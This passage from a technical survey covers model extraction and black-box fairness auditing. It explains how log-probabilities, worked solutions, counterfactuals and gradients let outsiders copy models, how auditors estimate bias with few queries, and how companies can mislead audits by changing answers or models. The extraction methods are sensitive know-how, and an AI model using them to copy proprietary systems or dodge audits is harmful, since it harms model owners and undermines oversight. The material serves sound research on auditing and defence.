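Normalised log-probabilities leave much less uncertainty because the provider computes them over all tokens, including the hidden ones. The hidden tokens' total probability is therefore 100% minus the visible total. If the interface reports 90% and 0.61% for the same two tokens, the hidden ones share the remaining 9.4%. Only the division of that 9.4% is unknown, so the diameter falls from 0.87 to 0.094.

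Nie and colleagues measured U and the hidden tokens' actual probability at 3,200 prompt positions in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. U averaged 0.908 with 20 visible tokens and 0.809 with 100. The hidden tokens' actual probability averaged only 0.176 with 20 visible, and this is the relevant figure for the many commercial interfaces that return normalised log-probabilities.

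An outsider who knows which public model the target came from can narrow down the possibilities further. If fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, the average diameter at 20 visible tokens falls from 0.908 to 0.492. This assumption is risky, because even an allowance of 5 was too small at 21% of positions in the heavily fine-tuned model tested.

They also derived a lower bound on the outsider's worst-case error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the guessed one. An outsider who sees only the logits 8 and 3 must choose how much probability to reserve for the hidden tokens. Reserving 39% gives the same divergence, 0.50, whether the hidden tokens' true share is zero or the full 87%, and any other choice does worse in one of these two cases. For the Qwen3 model with 20 visible tokens, the lower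 bound is 0.538. The true worst-case error may be higher, and its exact value is an open question when U is this large.

These limits apply to a single position. An outsider can combine outputs from many positions, as in the recovery of a model's final layer, or add a token to the prompt and query the model again. A large U therefore doesn't show that the model is safe from copying.

### Skill recovered from scores and from text

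Nie and colleagues then tested how much of a skill each kind of output passes on. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They treated this 40.6-point gain as the target's private capability. Each surrogate started from the same base model, and its score is the share of those points that it gained. The figures are averages over three training runs.

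| What the surrogate trained on | Accuracy | Private capability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, nothing from the target | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-K scores on maths questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits on maths questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 worked solutions written by the target | 43.0% | 96.1% |

On ordinary text, the surrogate trained on full logits had almost the same next-token probabilities as the target, with 99% less divergence than after training without the target. Yet it recovered little more than half of the skill, probably because the logits came from positions in the questions and its training data included none of the target's worked solutions. The experiment therefore compares outputs that differ both in how much detail they hold and in whether they come from questions or solutions. An outsider who requests scores for every token of a generated solution gets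 both the detailed scores and the worked solution. A surrogate trained on solutions and logits together recovered 102.6% of the skill, which is full recovery within the margin of error.

The 12% figure for top-K scores is less solid than the 96% for text. It came from normalised scores, so the large values of U can't explain it, and it is barely above the 8.4% of the surrogate that learned nothing from the target. Another method, which used top-K scores on Wikipedia text, recovered 27.8%, even though its probabilities were further from the target's than that surrogate's were. In a second test, on short programming tasks, full logits lost their advantage over top-K scores (44% against 46%), but generated programs still recovered far more, at 100%.

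The worked solutions contained both the target's reasoning and its final answers, and the experiment didn't test them separately. Final answers alone would give a surrogate the label for each question but not the steps leading to it. Nie and colleagues point to the work on DeepSeek-R1, which showed that models can learn reasoning skills by training on another model's written reasoning, without its logits. This gives developers a motive to hide the reasoning. Hiding it would also make auditing harder, because written reasoning can suggest which inputs to test next, even though the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

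The experiment also differs greatly from an attack on a commercial model. The target was tiny, its skill was narrow, and the surrogate started from the target's own base model, which an outsider usually can't get for a closed system. Nie and colleagues measured skill only with a target and surrogate of the same size, on one family of mathematics tasks plus the programming check. When they paired a 1.7-billion-parameter target with a 0.6-billion-parameter surrogate, they measured only how well the surrogate's probabilities matched the target's. In that test, training on top-K scores gave a worse match than training without the target.

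If the pattern holds for larger models, hiding probabilities hinders auditors more than it hinders attackers who want to copy a model's skills. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't include an audit. Suppose an auditor suspects that changing the name on a job application lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 54% to 50%. With log-probabilities, the auditor can check this with two queries. With text alone, the auditor has to repeat each query about 2,400 times to estimate each probability to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. (If the model reasons before it answers, the auditor has to repeat the queries in either case.) Hiding probabilities does protect the final layer, but attackers can still collect worked solutions, which are the most productive output for copying a skill.

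### Explanations of individual decisions

Simple decision systems produce no text to learn from, but some return explanations. The lender's model has weights of 1.5 on income and −2 on debt and a constant of 0.5, and the refused applicant has an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.5. A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant what would have led to approval. A gradient explanation lists how fast the probability changes with each input.

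| What the lender returns | For this applicant | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused | One applicant on the refused side of the line |
| Probability | 0.450 | One equation in the three parameters |
| Counterfactual with the smallest total change | Debt of 0.4 | One point on the line, and that debt weighs at least as much as income |
| Counterfactual at the smallest straight-line distance | Income of 0.248, debt of 0.436 | The whole line, and so every decision |
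| Probability and gradient | 0.450, with slopes of 0.371 and −0.495 | All three parameters, and so every probability |

The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. The change from (0.2, 0.5) to the counterfactual, (0.248, 0.436), is (0.048, −0.064), which is proportional to (3, −4), so the line has the form 3 × income − 4 × debt + c = 0. Substituting the counterfactual gives c = 1. An applicant therefore gets approval only if debt is below 0.25 + 0.75 × income. This is the same rule that took three queries to find from probabilities, but the outsider still doesn't know how quickly the probability rises on either side of the line.

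Dividing each slope in a gradient by p(1 − p), here 0.2475, also gives the weights 1.5 and −2, and the probability then fixes the constant. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), when interfaces that return gradients as explanations were still hypothetical. On a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, one gradient gave as much information as 784 predictions, one for each pixel. Copying a small convolutional network to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference. On two larger image networks, the advantage shrank to about tenfold.

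Part of this reduction comes from counting queries rather than the numbers returned, since each gradient contains as many numbers as the input. Some explanation tools also run the model many times to produce one explanation, so Oksuz and colleagues want studies to state whether they count the outsider's requests or the runs of the model. Even with gradients, one attack they review needed 2.5 million queries to make an 81% accurate copy of a photograph classifier, down from 20 million without them.

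### Counterfactuals on linear models and trees

How much a counterfactual reveals depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one counterfactual is enough to find the boundary of any linear model, however many features it has, if the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. If the lender minimises the total change instead, the measure has corners and the outsider needs up to p + 1 counterfactuals for p features, unless the starting point lies on the boundary. A second refused applicant, with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 1, would learn that the debt limit at that income was 0.85. The points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.85) are already enough to determine the lender's line.

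A lender can also give robust counterfactuals, which stay on the approved side even if the applicant's figures shift by a set safety margin. An outsider who knows the margin then needs twice as many queries to copy the model, p + 1 robust counterfactuals and p + 1 ordinary decisions, which is still a small number. The proofs assume that the lender returns the exact optimum and accepts any real numbers as inputs. Otto and colleagues add that banking rules favour linear models because people can interpret them, so the easiest models to copy are common in a field where people most want explanations.

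Decision trees are vulnerable as well. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack in which the outsider starts at the centre of the input space and asks for the closest counterfactual. If the closest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4), the tree must split the second feature at 0.4, so the outsider divides the space there and repeats the question in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision, and the outsider has found a complete region of the tree. The attack copies decision trees and random forests exactly, and for single trees it took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

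This attack is powerful because it can ask about a whole region at once, which amounts to an equivalence query. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that commercial interfaces rarely offer this. The number of queries can also grow very quickly when a tree splits many features many times.

### When an explanation adds nothing

Magara and colleagues also show that an attack can use an explanation without learning anything about the model from it. They analyzed an earlier attack that uses two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP scores each feature's contribution to a decision. LIME also scores features, but it first sorts numerical features into bins and returns the bin edges. The attack used the scores to choose which features to change and the bin edges to choose their new values.

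Across 30 combinations of data set and model type, choosing features by their SHAP scores gave no better copies than choosing them at random. The average difference was −0.16 percentage points of fidelity, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to 1.35. Using the bin edges from LIME explanations raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of a background data set, and attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did equally well. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points, only when the attackers' data lacked most of the classes.

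Their own attack made a few improvements to how queries are chosen and used no explanations. On numerical data, it still beat the earlier attack by 7 points, and by 16.3 points when the service withheld the edges. Withholding explanations would therefore protect little. These results cover default settings on tabular data and don't extend to counterfactuals or gradients, which depend directly on the target's parameters.

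### Explanations for auditors and applicants

An auditor can use the same geometry as someone stealing the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a linear model uses a feature such as postcode, which may stand in for race. Without explanations, the auditor can test pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. As in the random check on a surrogate, about 300 pairs are enough if the postcode changes the decision in more than 1% of such pairs. If the model also returns the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, one query is enough, because the postcode stays the same in the counterfactual only if its weight is zero.

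The auditor has to trust the explanation and know which distance measure the company uses. The counterfactual with the smallest total change altered only the refused applicant's debt, so an auditor who applied the test to it would wrongly conclude that the model ignores income. The measure that suits the audit reveals the model's entire boundary. Using the smallest total change instead makes the lender's model harder to copy, but it also makes the quickest audit unreliable.

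Explanations can reveal private information about people as well as details of the model. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, outsiders reconstructed a person's private data from that person's explanation report. In another, they used the distance between a record and its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. On one credit data set, this second attack identified 5% of the training records with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it did little better than guessing in several other tests.

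A company can't always withhold explanations for these reasons, because European law entitles some people to them. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers people significantly and adversely affected by certain high-risk systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, they can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, stresses that this right matters only where the EU's data protection law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

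That older right comes close to requiring counterfactuals. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, and that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. A trade secret also does not justify refusing all information, according to a summary of the judgment in Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

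These rights concern one real decision at a time, while the extraction attacks assume that the outsider can choose inputs freely. This difference gives a linear model limited protection. If a lender whose model uses 20 features told every refused applicant exactly how far one figure had to change, 20 applicants who pooled their letters would usually have enough points to reconstruct the boundary. The lender could prevent this by rounding the figures or naming only the main reasons, and Article 86 doesn't require exact thresholds. But vaguer reasons are harder to contest, and the European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

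## Auditing by rebuilding the model or by measuring one property

An auditor can learn a lot from a model's decisions alone, without explanations that depend on the company's cooperation. In a reconstruction audit, the auditor builds a surrogate from the target's answers and inspects it. In direct estimation, the auditor queries the target about a sample of people from each group and compares the approval rates. The auditor can use a surrogate to answer questions that come up later, but a surrogate is also what a thief wants. Direct estimation measures one property without building a copy, though it can take thousands of queries. Some newer methods use search techniques from reconstruction to measure a single property with fewer queries.

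### Copies that people can read

Some early reconstruction audits used surrogates simple enough for people to read. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, copied complex models as small decision trees. The auditor fits a probability distribution to sample data and grows the tree from the top. At each branch, the auditor generates many artificial inputs that reach it, queries the target on them, and picks the test that best separates the answers. The trees' agreement with three target classifiers, measured by F1 score, ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

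They used the trees to study how a model that predicted school grades depended on gender. Gender appeared in the trees from 7 of 10 runs. In those runs, the model's predictions for male and female students differed by an average of 0.49 points on a 20-point scale, compared with 0.25 points in the other three. The trees also showed which students were affected, which a comparison of averages would have missed. In one run, a branch containing 39% of the students accounted for 67% of the overall effect, and in most runs the affected students were those with low grades in another class. In the companion paper *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), a tree copied from a model of diabetes risk exposed a causal problem, which a physician confirmed.

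Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, audited models that they couldn't query. They used records that included each person's score from the model and what later happened to that person. They trained one readable model to predict the score and another of the same type to predict the outcome, then looked for features that the two models treated differently. To check the method, they applied it to a weapon possession score whose formula was public. The model trained to predict this score recovered the correct weights of 3, 1 and 1 for the three features in the formula and gave all other features a weight of zero.

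They then examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It rated African Americans as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the recorded outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues caution that those outcomes may reflect discrimination. They also tested whether their records lacked a feature that the score used. If a missing feature helps predict reoffending, both readable models should make their largest errors on the same people. Both models did so for COMPAS, so some of the missing feature's effect may appear in the surrogate as the effect of features in the data.

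### Searching among candidate models

An auditor who can query a model doesn't have to rely on existing records. Ajarra and Basu describe a general method for auditing a model by reconstructing it, provided it comes from a known family of models.

1. The auditor starts with every model in the family as a candidate.
2. The auditor picks a person from the pool on whom the remaining candidates disagree, and queries the target about that person.
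3. The auditor discards every candidate that gives a different answer from the target.
4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the query budget runs out.
5. The auditor takes any remaining candidate as the surrogate, computes its approval rate for each group, and reports the largest gap between two groups.

In their version, the auditor computes these rates on the people already queried. The auditor chose those people because they were hard to classify, so they are not a representative sample. Running the surrogate on a fresh sample avoids this problem and requires no further queries.

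This procedure uses queries on every disagreement between candidates, including those that hardly affect the parity gap. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) showed how an auditor can stop earlier. The auditor computes the parity gap of each remaining candidate and stops once all the gaps are nearly equal, even if the candidates still disagree about many individuals.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least t. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The parity gap in approval rates is then 0.25t for t up to 0.8 and 1 − t above that, so it lies between 0 and 0.2. To estimate the gap to within 0.05, an auditor first asks about a score of 0.4. If the lender approves, t is at most 0.4 and the gap is between 0 and 0.1, so an estimate of 0.05 is close enough. If the lender refuses, the auditor asks about a score of 0.9. If the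 lender approves that score, the gap is between 0.1 and 0.2; otherwise it is between 0 and 0.1. Two queries are always enough to estimate the gap, but if the lender refuses at 0.4 and approves at 0.9, t could still be anywhere between those scores.

Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable for large families of models, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical algorithm. The auditor fits a trial model to the answers so far and assembles a small test set of inputs. Among the models that agree with the trial model on this set, the auditor looks for those with the largest and smallest parity gaps. If the two gaps differ by more than twice the permitted error, the auditor adds inputs on which one of the two models differs from the trial model, then searches again. Once the gaps are close enough, the auditor queries the target on the whole set. If every answer matches the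 trial model, the estimate is the midpoint of the two gaps. Otherwise the auditor fits a new trial model and starts again. With a million candidates, the auditor restarts at most about 20 times if each trial model follows the majority of the remaining candidates.

They tested the algorithm on logistic regression models, one trained on COMPAS data and one on student records, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries. At every budget, the algorithm left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or ordinary active learning. A narrow range also limits how far the company could change the gap afterwards by switching to another model that gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

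How many queries an auditor can save by choosing them carefully depends on the family of models. For linear models with d features and normally distributed groups, Yan and Zhang prove that the number of queries needed is roughly the smaller of d and 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. With 20 features and an error of 0.01, that is about 20 queries rather than 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But for very rich families, they prove that some targets and populations require on the order of 1/ε² queries whatever the method, as many as random sampling needs. An auditor of a large neural network therefore has no general guarantee that choosing queries carefully will help.

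### How the copy's errors reach the audit

If the auditor runs out of queries before the candidates' gaps converge, the surrogate's errors carry over into the audit. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the target on a share e1 of one group and e2 of another. If all the disagreements in a group go the same way, the surrogate's approval rate for that group is wrong by e1 or e2. The parity gap can therefore be wrong by up to e1 + e2 when the surrogate approves too many people in one group and too few in the other.

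The table shows what this means for a surrogate that agrees with the target on 95% of all applicants.

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Where the disagreements are | Disagreement in the smaller and larger group | Largest error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spread evenly | 5% and 5% | 10 points |
| 10% | Spread evenly | 5% and 5% | 10 points |
| 10% | All in the larger group | 0% and 5.6% | 5.6 points |
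| 10% | All in the smaller group | 50% and 0% | 50 points |

With two equal groups, the error is at most 10 points, wherever the disagreements are. Yan and Zhang prove that, in general, the error is at most the overall disagreement divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants, the surrogate has to agree with the target on at least 99.5% of all applicants to guarantee an error of at most 5 points.

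These are worst cases, since wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals within a group partly cancel. But auditors can't count on this cancellation, because Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates tend not to reproduce the target's mistakes. If those mistakes are mostly wrongful refusals in one group, the surrogate's errors will mostly be approvals, which hide the bias. Ajarra and Basu add that ordinary reconstruction ignores group membership, so its errors can be larger in some groups than in others.

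The random check on a finished surrogate also works for the parity gap if the auditor runs it in each group. If the surrogate agrees with the target on all of 146 random members of each group, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two models disagree on at most 2.5% of each group, which would put their parity gaps within 5 points of each other.

### Sampling people from each group

Direct estimation needs no surrogate and no knowledge of the target's model family. The auditor draws n people at random from each group, queries the target about all of them, and subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's.

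Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sample can mislead. The probability that the approval rate among n random people differs from the group's true rate by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The gap is correct to within 0.05 if each rate is correct to within 0.025. For 95% confidence overall, each rate may fail with a probability of 2.5%, so

2e^(−2n × 0.025²) = 0.025, which gives n = ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²), or about 3,506.

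The audit therefore takes about 7,012 queries for two groups, whether the target is a credit model with three parameters or a language model with hundreds of billions.

The figure is also conservative. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the two rates lowers it to 1,476 people per group, and the normal approximation common in opinion polling gives at most 769. All three figures grow with the inverse square of the error, so reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 times as many people.

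The less often the target approves people, the smaller the error must be. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, no group's selection rate should be below 80% of the highest group's rate. Rates of 50% and 40% are exactly at that limit, with a gap of 10 percentage points. Rates of 5% and 4% are also at the limit, but the gap is 1 point, which is too small to detect using an estimate with an error of 5 points.

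Ajarra and Basu's claim that direct estimation reduces the risk of reconstruction is doubtful for simple models. About 3,000 decisions on random applicants are enough to locate a single threshold to within 0.001, so the 7,012 decisions collected for the audit would reveal a lender's cutoff. The risk is small for a large language model, because 7,012 yes-or-no answers contain less than a kilobyte of information.

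### Auditing a language model with small surrogates

Yan and Zhang's search is impractical for language models, because no auditor can represent all the models that might have produced the answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts it by searching among much smaller models. Their method, BAFA, audits systems that give each text a score, such as the probability that a comment is toxic.

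BAFA measures a gap in AUC (area under the curve) instead of the parity gap. AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. If AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the AUC gap is 0.14, and the system is worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when they are about the second group. Unlike an audit of the parity gap, this requires the auditor to know which comments really are toxic.

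In each round, the auditor trains two copies of BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, to match every score collected so far to within 0.01. Within that limit, the auditor trains one copy to have the largest possible AUC gap and the other to have the smallest. The two gaps are the ends of an interval that should contain the target's gap, and the midpoint is the estimate. The auditor then queries the target on the 16 texts whose scores differ most between the two copies before starting the next round.

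Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two targets. One was a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14 on CivilComments, a collection of news-site comments. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, which judged from short biographies in the Bias in Bios collection whether a person was a professor. Its gap between men and women was between 0.02 and 0.045. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a given level. In the middle column, the auditor computed the same interval but used stratified sampling, which draws texts at random in proportion to the size of each group.

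| Data | Error | BAFA | Interval with stratified sampling | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling in the best case and 5 times fewer on the commercial model at the same error. Most of the saving came from bounding the gap with surrogates, which cut queries 13-fold on CivilComments at an error of 0.02. Choosing the texts cut them by a further factor of 3. The last row means little, since an auditor who reported a gap of zero without sending any queries would also have been within 0.05.

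A real auditor might not save as many queries as the experiments did. The researchers knew the true gap, so they could see when the error was small enough. An auditor has to judge by the width of the interval, which the experiments didn't use as a stopping rule. In tuning runs with the version of BAFA in the table, the midpoint of the final interval was within about 0.025 of the true gap on average, but the interval was about 0.17 wide. An auditor who waited for a narrow interval would have kept sending queries long after the estimate was good.

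The interval was also unreliable on the commercial model. It contained the true gap in at least 95% of rounds on CivilComments but in only 33% to 37% on Bias in Bios, though it missed by just 0.01 on average. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and the target, and advise against treating the interval as a guarantee in such cases. Each BAFA audit also takes four to six hours on a graphics processor, so the method suits auditors who are limited more by queries than by computing power.

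They separately trained a surrogate to imitate the hate-speech classifier, to see when it could stand in for the target. After a few hundred queries the two models' scores agreed closely, and the surrogate often showed which group was worse off, but it got the size of the gap right only after about 500 to 750 queries. Before that, it agreed closely with the target overall while still getting the gap substantially wrong, as the arithmetic for the parity gap suggests can happen. BAFA could reach an error of 0.02 in 144 queries because it doesn't depend on a single surrogate being a good copy.

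### Queries that return only a difference

BAFA reduces the number of answers the auditor needs, but each answer still reveals the target's score for one text. In September 2026, Ajarra and Basu proposed showing the auditor less in each answer. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Ajarra and Basu call the function that gives this difference for every possible pair a bias probe.

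The lender approves applicants whose debt is below 0.25 + 0.75 × income. The auditor submits five pairs of income and debt and sees only the last column.

| Group A (income, debt) | Decision | Group B (income, debt) | Decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | Approved | (0.2, 0.5) | Refused | +1 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | Approved | (0.4, 0.3) | Approved | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.6) | Refused | (0.2, 0.7) | Refused | 0 |
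| (0.2, 0.6) | Refused | (0.6, 0.4) | Approved | −1 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | Approved | (0, 0.3) | Refused | +1 |

The differences average 0.2, which is the parity gap in the sample, where the lender approves three of five people in group A and two of five in group B. The average is the same however the auditor pairs the ten people, so an auditor who submits random pairs and averages the answers loses no precision compared with direct estimation. 1,476 pairs are enough for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence.

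Ajarra and Basu's algorithm, ALeBi, is designed to use fewer pairs. The auditor keeps a version space, the set of candidate probes consistent with the answers so far. The auditor draws pairs by a method fixed before the audit and queries only the pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree. When querying ends, the auditor picks any remaining probe and computes the parity gap from it. If that probe is wrong on 1% of pairs, the gap can be off by up to 2 percentage points, because a mistake can change a pair's value from +1 to −1.

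The auditor can also use the final probe to see how the disparity varies between groups. For instance, the auditor can average the differences over pairs with particular incomes to see whether the disparity is larger among poorer applicants. On COMPAS data, the estimated disparities were larger for non-white people with several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu warn that such a breakdown doesn't show that the feature caused the disparity.

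They prove limits on how many pairs an auditor needs to learn a probe. The limits depend on how varied the family of probes is, measured by its star number and by a counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with more than two values. The number of queries any method needs grows with this dimension and with the smaller of the star number and one divided by the permitted error. ALeBi comes within logarithmic factors of the minimum when the permitted error is well below one divided by the star number. For larger errors, it may exceed the minimum by a factor of up to the dimension.

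A probe can be much easier to learn than the model behind it. Ajarra and Basu give an example with two features and a straight-line boundary through the origin, where the star number is infinite for the models but 3 for the probes. However, the auditor in this example may only pair each point with its 90-degree rotation around the origin. Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that the star number of the probes is also infinite if the auditor may form any pair.

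### How much the probes conceal

A difference of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions, since it can arise in only one way, but a difference of zero doesn't show whether the lender approved or refused both people. In the five pairs above, the three non-zero answers reveal six of the ten decisions. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, 52% of random pairs give a non-zero answer. Each answer then carries an average of 1.46 bits of information, compared with 1.94 bits for two separate decisions, so only about a quarter of the information is lost.

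The protection disappears if the auditor can choose the pairs. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender refuses anyone with no income and the maximum debt. Pairing such an applicant with anyone from the other group reveals the other person's decision, and the auditor can then find the lender's line by bisection. The company therefore has to control how the auditor forms pairs. ALeBi does this by fixing the method of drawing them in advance, but the auditor then can't follow up a suspicious answer with a specially designed pair.

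Ajarra and Basu also present a computational barrier to extraction. Suppose an attacker has a finite list of candidate models, a finite list of permitted pairs and a budget of B queries. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most B pairs can tell all the candidates apart. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly. The proof shows that this problem is at least as hard as the test cover problem of finding the fewest tests that distinguish every item in a collection, such as medical tests that tell a list of diseases apart.

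The theorem does not show that recovering the model from its probes is intractable, although the paper describes it that way. An attacker only needs to identify or approximate the one model that the company uses, which doesn't require the smallest possible set of queries or a set that would identify every candidate. NP-completeness also describes the hardest cases, and a particular credit model may be easy to recover. The proof works just as well for ordinary queries, because every candidate in the constructed cases approves the first person in each pair, so the difference reveals exactly what the decision on the second person would. Choosing the smallest set of ordinary queries is therefore equally hard, yet people have copied linear models with a few dozen of them.

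Their experiments give more direct evidence. They define leakage by how far the answers shrink the list of candidate models. If 1,000 candidates fall to 20, the leakage is log2(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. In the tests, they instead counted the individual decisions each method revealed. ALeBi revealed far fewer than the reconstruction audit at every budget they tried. This is partly by design, since each query in a reconstruction audit reveals one decision. An attacker can also learn from the zeros, since each one rules out every candidate that would treat the two people differently.

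The experiments tested accuracy on COMPAS, student records and a German credit data set with four groups, using linear models, random forests and small neural networks as targets. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's estimates were generally much closer to the true gap than those from direct estimation or reconstruction. Reconstruction had almost no error when it identified the target among its candidates, but an auditor of a real company rarely has a list that is certain to include the target.

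In a comparison with Yan and Zhang's method on linear models trained on COMPAS data, ALeBi's error was 0.00002 and theirs was 0.00005. Both are thousandths of a percentage point, far below the uncertainty from any realistic sample of applicants. The practical case for bias probes therefore rests on how much they conceal. These experiments support a modest benefit for small models when the company controls the pairs, and they don't cover language models at all. (Ajarra and Basu also tested a version of ALeBi against companies that falsify some of their answers.)

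### Questions that need other methods

Some fairness questions need information that querying the target cannot supply. To learn whether a lender refuses creditworthy people more often in one group than in another, the auditor has to know who would have repaid, and lenders seldom learn this about the people they refuse. Yan and Zhang leave fairness measures that depend on true outcomes to future work, and BAFA can handle them only where labels already exist. For a language model that writes free text, someone also has to score each answer numerically before an auditor can estimate a gap, and any bias in that scoring affects the result.

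Rare and dangerous behaviour is harder to audit. Suppose a language model gives detailed help with building a weapon in one conversation in 100,000. An auditor would need about 300,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this once, and an estimate with an error of 0.05 can't distinguish the rate from zero. A surrogate could agree with the target in 99.999% of conversations and never show the behaviour, because the answers it learned from probably included no examples. An auditor who knew the exact rate in ordinary use would still know little about the danger, since people who want such help don't choose their prompts at random.

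Hartmann and colleagues distinguish auditing in this sense from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures in a model. Red teaming can find a dangerous answer that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't estimate how common such answers are. If testers find no failures, they may just not have tried the right prompt.

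## Audited companies that change their answers

Direct estimation, reconstruction and bias probes all rely on the target's answers, so a query audit shows only how an interface answered particular questions on particular days. A company can make the results misleading by giving the auditor false answers while its deployed system treats users differently, or by answering truthfully and changing the model afterwards. Regulators currently have to announce an audit in advance, which gives companies time to prepare, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

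Scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them, and critics of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since updated) reports that researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such discrepancies can also come from mistakes, so they don't prove an intent to deceive.

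Yan and Zhang introduced manipulation-proof auditing to deal with models that change after the audit. The company may switch to any model in the version space of its declared family. It has to keep the recorded answers because the auditor could repeat the questions. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if

diameter = max |μ(h) − μ(h′)| < ε,

where h and h′ range over the version space and μ is the audited property, here the parity gap.

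### Four fair answers and six unfair ones

Suppose ten people apply for a loan, five from each of two groups, and the auditor asks about two from each group. The lender approves one of the two in each group, so the parity gap in the audit is zero. The table shows two models the lender could use afterwards.

| Applicants | In the audit? | Model favouring A | Model favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Approved | Approved |
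| A2 | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| A3, A4, A5 | No | Approved | Refused |
| B1 | Yes | Approved | Approved |
| B2 | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| B3, B4, B5 | No | Refused | Approved |

The first model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the second does the reverse. Both give the recorded answers to all four queries. The gap can therefore be anything from +0.6 to −0.6, and the diameter is 1.2.

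### Models that can fit any data

The auditor might hope to do better by choosing the four applicants more cleverly. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that this is impossible if the company's model can produce any pattern of decisions. The diameter is then

2 − (qA + qB),

where qA and qB are the shares of each group that the auditor has asked about. In the example this is 2 − (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.2.

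The proof starts from the fact that the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about any other. The recorded answers contribute the same amount to the parity gap of every model in the version space, so they cancel when the auditor compares two models. The gap is largest when a model approves every unqueried applicant in group A and refuses every unqueried applicant in group B, and smallest when it does the opposite. The difference between these two gaps is the unqueried share of A plus the unqueried share of B. Only the number of queries in each group affects this difference, and a random sample can have the same numbers.

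To bring the diameter down to 0.1, an auditor would have to query the model about 95% of the members of each group. If each group has 500,000 members, the 7,012 random queries that measure the gap to within 0.05 leave a diameter of 1.986. Those queries measure the model that answered them, but the auditor can learn almost nothing from them about its replacement. A new random sample would measure the replacement just as well, provided the company couldn't tell the auditor's queries from those of ordinary users. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against one-off certificates than against auditing by query.

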